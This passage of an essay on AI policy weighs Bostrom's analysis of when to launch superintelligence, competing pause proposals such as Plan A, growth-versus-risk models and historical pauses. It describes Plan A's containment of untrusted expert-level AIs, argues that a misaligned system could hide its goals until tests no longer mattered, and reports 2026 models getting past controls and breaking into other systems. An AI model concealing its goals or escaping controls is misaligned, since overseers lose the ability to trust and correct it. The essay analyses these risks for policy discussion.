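| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 64 years | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 3.1 years | under 0.1% |

For existing people, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Very fast progress removes nearly all of the danger within a couple of years, so there is little reason to wait longer. When progress is very slow, each year of waiting lowers the risk from the launch by less than the risk of dying from ordinary causes that year. With a starting risk of 50%, no wait is worthwhile unless research cuts the risk by at least 2.3% a year. The best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls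 by 7% or 8% a year.

The two views differ even more when the starting risk is lower. In the previous section's example, the risk began at 20% and the best wait was 46 years. Under Bostrom's assumptions about existing people, the best choice for them is to launch immediately and accept the full 20% risk.

### How much depends on the assumptions

If people would live very long after a successful launch, exactly how long has little effect on the best wait. In the 50% example, the best wait would be 9.1 years instead of 9.4 if people could live for ever, but about 19.5 years if they gained only 20 years of life. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on whether superintelligence would extend life radically, and soon enough for people alive now.

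The death rate before the launch matters more. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's eight billion. The model's rate of 2.5% is about three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most happen in old age. The true rate among people now alive will climb as they age, but it will stay well below 2.5% for the next decade or two. With a rate of 1%, the best wait in the same example would be about 17 years. This correction is illustrative, but it lengthens the wait more than most of the refinements Bostrom considers.

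Bostrom also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A badly designed superintelligence, or one that obeyed a tyrant, might keep people alive in misery, which would be a reason to wait longer. On the other hand, he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of losing control of it could be higher than the chance of extinction.

A medical breakthrough could also justify a longer wait. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although much of the argument for hurrying assumes it is unlikely. Preserving people who die during the wait could also justify a longer one, if they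 could be revived.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

Discounting future years favours a later launch because it makes the distant centuries of an extended life less valuable, while the risk of dying at the launch remains near-term. A discount of 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

Discounting the future can shorten the best wait, rather than lengthen it, if life after superintelligence would also be better. Impatient people then lose something they value each year they wait for the improvement. If a year of life after the launch is worth two years of life now, the best wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with a 3% discount.

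Making the future even more attractive strengthens the case for launching immediately only up to a limit. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch if the risk was above about 34%. As Bostrom explains, once the future is good enough, people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it. They should keep waiting as long as the gain in safety outweighs the expected value lost to death and discounting.

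Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. Bostrom models this aversion to risk with a function in which extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many. Under his medium setting, which he takes from research in health economics, doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need roughly a 60% chance of surviving to accept the bet.

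Adding this to the version with a 3% discount and doubled quality of life raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The risk at launch is then 20.6%. The change is small partly because discounting has already reduced the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life at double quality are worth only about 65 years of present life.

These figures assume that people could launch the system today and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom also considers cases where nobody can build the system yet and safety research goes fastest just after it is built. In one case, the system is ten years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety work cuts it by 5% a year until the system arrives. If the arrival date is fixed, the best plan is to wait 1.3 years after the system is finished before launching it.

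If people can also speed up development, the best plan is to build the system at once and then wait the same 1.3 years. Superintelligence then arrives ten years earlier, but the risk at launch rises from about 16% to 26% (an illustrative calculation from his settings). He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is a case for a short pause at the end and against a long one beforehand. He also lists ways pauses can go wrong.

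### Old and young, rich and poor

People have conflicting interests in when to launch, which an average wait hides. In the 50% example, someone who expects to live another ten years would do best with a launch in about four months, while someone who expects another 60 would prefer to wait nearly 13 years (illustrative calculations with the same formula). People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

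Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this *prioritarian* weighting favours an earlier launch, because the worst-off tend to have fewer years left. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy with rich countries but doesn't close it.

How long it is best to wait depends on what makes somebody badly off. Some people think that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If they are right, the young have the stronger claim to protection, because they could lose most of a normal life in a failed launch. The best wait would then be significantly longer.

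Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He suspects it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence on whether a society should risk children's lives to give them the chance.

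Bostrom guesses that the effects of family ties on how long people would want to wait roughly cancel out. Grandparents may favor a longer wait for the sake of grandchildren who have most of their lives ahead of them, but younger people also care about parents and grandparents who may die soon.

### Do people care only about themselves?

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many readers work on AI risk, several of them objected that it leaves out things living people want, including good lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

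Leaving out concern for later generations makes a large difference. In an illustrative calculation using the 50% example, people willing to accept a 10% cut in their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. Because life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, even modest concern for the future can greatly reduce the risk.

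How much people care about the distant future is hard to measure. One critic pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on this planning than on comforts for current citizens, and leave large debts to future ones. In his view, concern for existing citizens describes government policy better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

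That may be true, but the critic didn't need to claim that governments weigh everyone equally. Almost any politician would consider worldwide infertility a disaster, even if everyone now alive lived happily. The pure person-affecting view can count only the harm to existing people, such as their grief at having no descendants, and the 2026 models leave out even that harm.

Another reader criticized a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as bad as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the certain killing monstrous. But it would leave survivors who could have descendants, so anyone who cares at all about the future should find the 97% chance of extinction even worse.

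Bostrom answered that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that such a lottery would kill some people and give others very long lives, which troubles people who care about equality. Neither reply explains why existing people should accept the risk of advancing technology if they also want humanity to continue.

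### Will the thresholds become policy?

Some readers also expected others to quote the paper's numbers without its conditions. Bostrom said this was plausible and had happened with much of his other work. He does not consider the person-affecting view correct by itself, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated moral outlook, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. In the paper, he says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

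At least one report has treated the analysis as a change of mind. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* mentions that the paper focuses on people alive today, but calls it "a striking evolution in his thinking" and presents the surgery analogy as his current view. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion about existing people in 2003, in the same article in which he argued that utilitarians should put safety first. But he chose to develop this side of the argument in 2026, and the paper's opening and conclusion present the surgery comparison as the right one without always repeating that the analysis covers only people alive today.

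In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay responding to the paper, Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice, while Bostrom can say that he only followed an assumption to its conclusion. He also doubts that the assumption describes existing people. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom also has none showing that people would accept the risks in his models.

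Haggstrom objects that the paper never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse a risky operation, but a launch of superintelligence would expose everyone to its risks, including people who would rather live out an ordinary life. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

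## Pausing a technology or all growth

The models so far have one decision-maker who can start or stop at will. In reality, several companies and governments could each go ahead alone, so a pause has to bind all of them, or at least the most advanced. Anyone who proposes a pause has to specify which activities stop, what work continues in the meantime, who checks that the others have stopped, and what ends the pause.

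*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and cap the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a system. Inspectors would check compliance with the cap by tracking AI chips, because training a leading system takes many of them. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would last until development could continue without risking catastrophe, but someone would still have to judge when that was the case.

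Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a system is. If researchers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, a fixed cap will allow systems that it used to block. Either the cap has to come down over time or the research has to stop too, and a ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on warehouses full of chips.

### Three routes to a pause

Bostrom describes three ways a pause could come about. In the first, a company ahead of its rivals uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new law or inspectors, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, since Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, and he finds it unclear who is ahead.

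How much a few months can improve safety depends on how fast research is progressing at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a finished system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If research cuts that risk by 10% a year, a three-month lead lowers it to about 49%. If working on the finished system brings the burst of progress that Bostrom expects, say 70% a year, the same lead lowers it to 37%.

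The leader might persuade the runner-up to stop as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many in the industry think a slowdown may become necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A pause could hold if each laboratory thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough and trusted the other to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that two equally matched laboratories each value winning at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If both pause until the work is safe, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. A laboratory that breaks the pause wins unless its system causes a catastrophe. If it puts that risk at 20%, breaking the pause is worth 0.8, so it will do so even when it knows that its rival has stopped. If it puts the risk at 60%, breaking the pause is worth only 0.4, so it would rather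 keep the pause. But it would still race if it thought its rival was racing, since stopping alone means certain defeat.

Competitors who fear the technology need only proof that the others have stopped, while those confident in it also need a penalty for cheating. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions during tests, but both were reportedly also working on more powerful models (Fortune, 2026).

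The second route is a moratorium imposed by one government. It can last as long as the law does, regardless of which developer is ahead. Bostrom thinks it is more likely than a company's pause to outlast its purpose, especially if it comes from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. An exemption for national security would move the work from companies into the military, where outsiders see less of it and a faction could use it to seize power. A government could instead permit development once a system meets set safety standards. Bostrom thinks this may be better in theory but doubts that officials could define the standards precisely enough.

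A national moratorium also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too. He proposes that the United States regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, a moratorium in the leading country would hold for longer than the gap of a few months suggests, but only until its rivals learned to make the advances themselves.

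The third route is an agreement among states to prohibit development. If it covers military projects and includes real inspection, it avoids the worst problem of a national moratorium. Bostrom mainly fears that such a ban would never end, because the work could not continue in any country. If inspection were weak, the work would continue, but only in secret programmes and in the states least willing to cooperate. He sees more promise in a limited deal, in which two countries with similarly advanced programmes suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the data centres are idle.

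States could also slow each other down without an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, considers a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects through sabotage and threats of sabotage. It finds that this world, like one with light regulation, carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It concludes that the only acceptable course is for governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, and then to halt it.

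### How Plan A would work

The most detailed plan for an international slowdown is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a year-by-year story. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how it would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. They then agree on a limit to how capable AI may become, and raise it together. Ordinary companies continue to train and sell AI below the limit. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts.

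Researchers then put millions or billions of these expert-level systems to work on making superintelligence safe. Because the systems may not be trustworthy, guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres, the network connections are so slow that copying a system out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies watch each other's work. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling stays below that level.

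Bostrom would also pause once a very capable system exists, but he would get there quickly, while Plan A slows the approach as well.

### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause can drive the work underground or abroad, and the people who continue are likely to be less careful. The pause then loses time for safety research without making the technology safer. Supporters of a pause reply that advanced AI is unusually easy to police because only a few companies design the chips, a few factories make them, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could require companies to declare. They estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars, adding 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

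The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a cheating government hides the other 1.5% and uses them for a dangerous military system. It calculates that this project would need more than a decade to set off an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

That estimate depends on how quickly the secret project could make its methods more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would need as many chips as the whole world had at the start of the deal. The secret project would have one sixty-seventh of that number. If its methods became twice as efficient every year, it would close the gap in about six years. For the gap to last a decade, efficiency could improve by no more than about 52% a year. The AI Futures Project has reason to expect slow progress, since finding better methods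 takes large experiments and the secret project would have few chips to run them on. A fundamentally more efficient way of training AI, perhaps found by a small laboratory that nobody was watching, would close the gap sooner.

### The abrupt restart

If the pause covers only the training of new systems, factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving methods. Developers then have a large stock of both when the pause ends, which writers on AI call an *overhang*. Years of progress could follow in a rush, among people who have had no practice with the systems in between. Kokotajlo expects that if a deal broke down after some years, the competing developers would have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. If research sped up in proportion, a year's work would take about five weeks at ten times the speed, or less than four days at a hundred times.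 These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the speedup, since some steps take time however many chips are available.

Plan A's remedy for the extra hardware is that each side could destroy the data centres built since the agreement if the deal collapsed, so that a renewed race would begin roughly where the old one left off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". But nobody can destroy a published method, and Plan A would have companies publish nearly everything about how they train their systems, so that outsiders can check whether the work is safe. A renewed race might therefore start with the old level of hardware and years of additional knowledge on all sides.

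In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom's summary, the ban would cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms as well as the systems themselves. If it worked, it would prevent much of the overhang, but states would have to police research as well as computing infrastructure.

### Who controls the enforcers

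Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could make the future more totalitarian. The danger grows as hardware and methods improve. Inspectors can leave ordinary people alone while a dangerous system takes a data centre the size of a small city, but they would have reason to inspect every university if a university computer were enough. Alexander thinks agreements between countries that distrust each other would then become impossible, because anyone could hide a few machines. He says stopping hardware from getting that far might take measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown.

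Plan A tries to limit this power by having no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would only verify compliance. Companies would have to open up their research but could keep their customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo also argues that racing is worse for freedom than a pause, because whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to win any domestic political struggle. He says a president can't become dictator by threatening his own cities with nuclear weapons but might become one by using a superintelligence.

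Supporters of an international halt concede that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they expect it to open fewer than a race would. Their case is fairly good for the first decade or so, because inspecting chips is quite different from watching citizens. It weakens as hardware gets cheaper, and a pause without a time limit will eventually reach the point that worries Alexander.

### Reasons to postpone again

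In the last section's formula, the risk at which people should stop waiting does not change over time. But real decision-makers may find a new reason to wait whenever the date to stop arrives. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the edge of the cold water. He suggests that one cause is *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to discount the next few moments far more steeply than the distant future.

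This can reverse a decision. Suppose people divide the weight they give a future event by one plus the number of years until it happens. Launching a superintelligence brings dread with a weight of 10 on the day and a benefit with a weight of 15 a year later. Ten years before the launch, the benefit counts for 1.25 and the dread for 0.91, so everyone supports the plan. On launch day, the dread counts for 10 and the benefit for 7.5, so they postpone it, and they do the same on the next launch date.

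Consistent people could also postpone for ever. Those who control the launch will mostly be neither very old nor very ill, so a wait of decades suits them. By then, similar people will hold their posts and have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if several actors could launch. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Better enforcement makes it harder for anyone to launch during a pause, so it also makes the pause more likely to last for ever.

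The natural remedy is to tie the end of the pause to evidence instead of a date. For AI, such evidence may be hard to get. Kokotajlo points out that a capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer had to, so passing every test would not prove that it was safe. He uses this to explain why a pause of a few months is not enough. It also means that the officials responsible for ending a pause could always reasonably object that the evidence might be misleading.

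Other failures could make a later pause harder to achieve. If governments pause too early and see no clear benefit, Bostrom expects them to be less willing to pause when it matters. If campaigners fail to get a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may also ignore their next call for one. He adds that a failed campaign could still do some good by raising money for safety research.

### The current proposals

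The proposals now under discussion differ most in how they would end.

| Proposal | What stops | What goes on | Length | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's global ban (2025) | Advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms | Life without more advanced AI | Unlimited | None in the proposed treaty |
| Future of Life Institute's open letter (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Other AI | Unlimited until the condition is met | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
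| Plan A (July 2026) | Uncontrolled racing, and later any AI above the level of top experts | Fast but monitored AI development, then safety research by expert-level AI | To about 2040, longer if needed | Great confidence that the AIs are aligned |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | Nothing yet | AI development, and work on tools for slowing it | None given | None given |

Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for its call. The institute's demand for public support is close to the majority consent that Haggstrom asked for.

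"Pacing the Frontier" is the mildest of the proposals, but its signatories, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, are the closest to the work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. They said that the world lacks the tools to slow progress across the industry, and asked the United States government to "support an international effort" to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026).

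This request fits the argument about option value, since tools for pausing are worth having even if nobody uses them. But a government could build everything the signatories want without settling the hardest questions: what would trigger a pause, how long it should last and what would end it.

Many critics reject Plan A because they don't expect superintelligence soon, and Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who holds that view should oppose the plan. Others think that neither Washington nor Beijing would ever agree to it. Its supporters argue that China would have a motive to agree if it were losing the race, because an enforced tie would be better than losing. Plan A itself puts the chance that something like it happens at only 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He accepts the comparison with Russian roulette, which Bostrom rejects, but defends the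 plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

The disagreement between Plan A and a full shutdown is mainly about how long an agreement would last. Alexander expects deals to break down over time. The arms-control treaties START and New START held for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran, by his count, lasted barely two years. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

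The survival formula from earlier can express this dispute. Let c be the yearly chance that the deal collapses into a race, q the chance of surviving that race, and r the rate of safety progress as before. Leaving out other hazards, people should stop waiting when the risk of going ahead falls to

p* = c(1 - q) / (c + r)

Suppose that half of all races end well and that safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year. If the agreement to pause has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, people should wait until the risk is about 4.5%. If the yearly chance is 5%, which gives the agreement an average life of 20 years, they should go ahead at about 17% (illustrative calculations). A greater chance of collapse can therefore justify going ahead at a higher risk.

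Nate Soares, the co-author of the proposed global ban, questions the rate of progress instead. He expects people who use AI to work on safety to reach wrong answers and to press on when they should back off. The risk would then stay the same while the researchers believed it was falling. He still praises Plan A, because a competent attempt might produce enough evidence to persuade governments to shut everything down. The AI Futures Project sympathises with a shutdown but thinks it would be unstable and hard to get countries to accept. Its plan keeps AI advancing and pays people a share of the gains partly to give them a reason to stay in the deal.

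### Halting all growth

A civilisation could also try to wait by stopping all technological development and economic growth, so that no new technology would appear to threaten it. None of the proposals in the table includes this. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in their scenario the American economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s. Mowshowitz finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan could still work with much slower growth.

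Several economists have argued that halting all growth would make people less safe, because richer societies spend more on safety. Bostrom traces the idea to the economist Charles Jones. As people get richer, each extra dollar they spend adds less to their lives, while another year of life stays as valuable as ever, so they spend a growing share of their income on staying alive.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a year of life is 5 - 1/c, where c is yearly consumption. At a consumption of 1, a person would give up 4 units of consumption, or four years' worth, for an extra year of life. At a consumption of 2, they would give up 18 units, or nine years' worth. Doubling their income makes them willing to give up four and a half times as much. This result depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If the value of a year instead rises with the square root of consumption,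 people will give up two years' worth at any income, so rising income gives them no reason to spend a larger share of it on safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to existential risk in 2020. He argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In his account, yearly risk rises with technology, then falls as societies spend more on safety. Faster growth raises the risk in the near term but gets people through the dangerous period sooner, which can improve their chance of surviving in the long run. In later work with the economist Philip Trammell, he criticised models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, because people who stop developing remain exposed to any risky technology that already exists.

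Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous period lasts until technology has doubled four times, and that each year carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. With growth of 2% a year, the period lasts about 139 years and the total risk is 13%. With growth of 1%, it lasts 277 years and the risk is 24%. If growth is 2% but stops completely for 50 years, the risk rises from 13% to 17%. If growth stops permanently, the dangerous period never ends, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

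The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compared humanity to a climber on a cliff without safety gear, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is and is safe only at the top. In one of his examples, the world stops developing in the 1920s and depends on fossil fuels, with no way to replace them, until the climate changes or the fuel runs out. A world that stopped today would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer viruses, but would never get the better vaccines and sensors that might protect it. It would also struggle to restart, since people who give up research lose the skills to resume it.

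### When growth does not buy safety

These arguments work best for state risks, which build up with time. If the danger comes from each new technology as it arrives, going faster changes little. Suppose each of the four doublings carries a one-off risk of 2%. The total risk is about 8% whether they take a century or a millennium.

Speed may also make each step more dangerous, because people have less time to notice what is going wrong. In the example above, suppose that doubling the rate of growth quadruples the yearly risk. The dangerous period would then last half as long at 4% growth as at 2%, but the total risk would be 24%, compared with 13% at 2% growth and 7% at 1% growth. Faster growth raises the total risk, instead of lowering it, whenever the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to speed. Supporters of an AI pause believe this happens when AI takes over AI research.

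In 2024, Jones reached a more cautious result for AI, using a model in which AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people run it. How long they should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Rich people who gain little from further growth should stop early. If AI also lowers ordinary death rates, they should accept far more risk, for much the same reason as in Bostrom's calculations.

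Willingness to pay for safety also reduces risk only if someone actually pays. The simpler growth models assume a single planner who spends on everyone's behalf. A real country that prevents a worldwide catastrophe bears the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. If a country has 4% of the world's population and considers only its own citizens, it will count only 4% of the benefit. Wealth makes all countries more willing to spend on safety, but it doesn't make them cooperate, and it also lets them buy better weapons.

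Finally, wealth can buy safety only if some protection exists. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014, through measures such as better materials, building rules and alarms. He treats this as a model for protecting people by making their surroundings safer. But he argues that defences do not automatically keep pace with the discovery of new threats, because they often require a whole society to act together, which it can do only as fast as its institutions allow. He also thinks superintelligence would very likely discover "recipes for ruin", his term for simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity. If such recipes exist and have no affordable defence, becoming richer only leads a civilisation to discover them sooner.

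## What past pauses show

Past pauses have been far shorter than the ones people now want for superintelligence. The longest of the cases below lasted just over three years, and each halted only part of a field or part of a country's activity. But they show how people stop, what they do with the time, and why they start again.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

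In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories wanted the halt to last until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a date for reconsidering the question.

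No law backed the request, but nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and several signatories were among the scientists best placed to do them first.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The voluntary halt had lasted seven months. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

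In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the precautions into guidelines for anyone it funded. Riskier experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. At most one cell in 100 million could be able to maintain the foreign DNA under natural conditions. Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama spent more than a year breeding a strain that met this standard. The strain needed a nutrient that the human gut doesn't supply, and bile killed it.

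Most of the evidence that the danger was small came after the halt. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that researchers could not accidentally turn the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began loosening its rules in 1979. A total ban would have ruled out the mouse experiment, which was the kind of work Berg's letter had asked people to defer.

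The best-known breach happened in 1977, under the written rules, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene. They later destroyed the material.

### Gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new ability. The disputed kind makes viruses deadlier or more infectious to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt, which lasted about a year.

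In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to stop them voluntarily.

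The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on this research. Anyone could check whether that had happened, but a new policy would not necessarily make the experiments safer. The government commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Its report ran to more than 1,000 pages, but the analysts found so little data on laboratory accidents that they mostly compared the risks of different experiments instead of estimating how likely each was to cause a pandemic.

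The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years and two months, when its parent department adopted a framework for extra review of risky proposals. The viruses were no less dangerous than in 2014, and the main change was who had to approve the work.

The halt was also narrow. It covered only federal money and three groups of viruses, so private and foreign laboratories could carry on. The NIH later exempted ten of the 21 stopped projects, five on flu and five on MERS. In 2016 it decided that the pause did not cover a grant for work on hybrid bat coronaviruses, some of it done in Wuhan. The researchers had to stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. Scientists still argue about that decision. The 2017 framework did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

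### New Zealand's closed border

Of these cases, New Zealand most closely resembles a population hiding from a threat that continues outside. On 19 March 2020 the government closed the border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. From April it held new arrivals in guarded hotels for two weeks. A strict lockdown that began in late March stopped COVID-19 from spreading inside the country, and by June people were living almost normally.

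New Zealand's government had no exit condition at first, because nobody knew whether a vaccine would work. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which most New Zealanders eventually received, had its main trial in countries with large epidemics, with about 43,000 volunteers. Of the 170 people who caught COVID-19 in the trial's main analysis, 162 had received the placebo. New Zealand could not have run that trial at home because hardly anybody there was catching the virus, so its way out depended on people elsewhere taking risks while it waited safely.

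In August 2021 New Zealand's government published a plan to reopen the border in stages from early 2022, once the vaccination campaign was over. The more infectious Delta variant entered the country that same month and spread through Auckland, which spent more than three months in lockdown. In October the government stopped trying to eliminate the virus and promised to end lockdowns once 90% of eligible people in every health district had had two doses. It ended them in early December, before every district had reached that level. The border reopened in stages from February 2022 and fully on 31 July, 28 months after it closed.

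About 50 people had died of COVID-19 in New Zealand by the end of 2021. Statistics New Zealand recorded roughly 32,600 deaths from all causes in 2020, down from 34,300 in 2019, partly because the closed border and the lockdown also kept out ordinary flu. The World Health Organization estimated that excess deaths (those beyond what earlier years would predict) were below zero in New Zealand for 2020 and 2021, compared with 109 per 100,000 people a year in Britain. By a rough calculation, Britain's rate would have meant about 11,000 excess deaths in New Zealand over the two years. Deaths then rose by about 10% in 2022, to 38,600, as the Omicron variant spread. Even so, estimates of excess deaths for the whole period from 2020 to 2023 are close to zero. Most New Zealanders were vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus, which was the purpose of the wait.

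The economy shrank by about 11% in the second quarter of 2020 and grew by about 14% in the third. Unemployment peaked at 5.3% and had fallen to 3.2% by the end of 2021. The response had other economic costs. The government spent roughly NZ$60 billion on it, house prices rose sharply, and inflation reached 7.3% in 2022. Tourism from abroad almost disappeared.

Citizens stuck overseas suffered too. The isolation hotels had far fewer rooms than people wanted, and for months the government allocated them by a kind of lottery. In 2022 the High Court ruled that this system had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to come home.

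### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

During 2026 both companies found that models in tests or training had got past their controls and, in some cases, broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also attributes the pause to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks.

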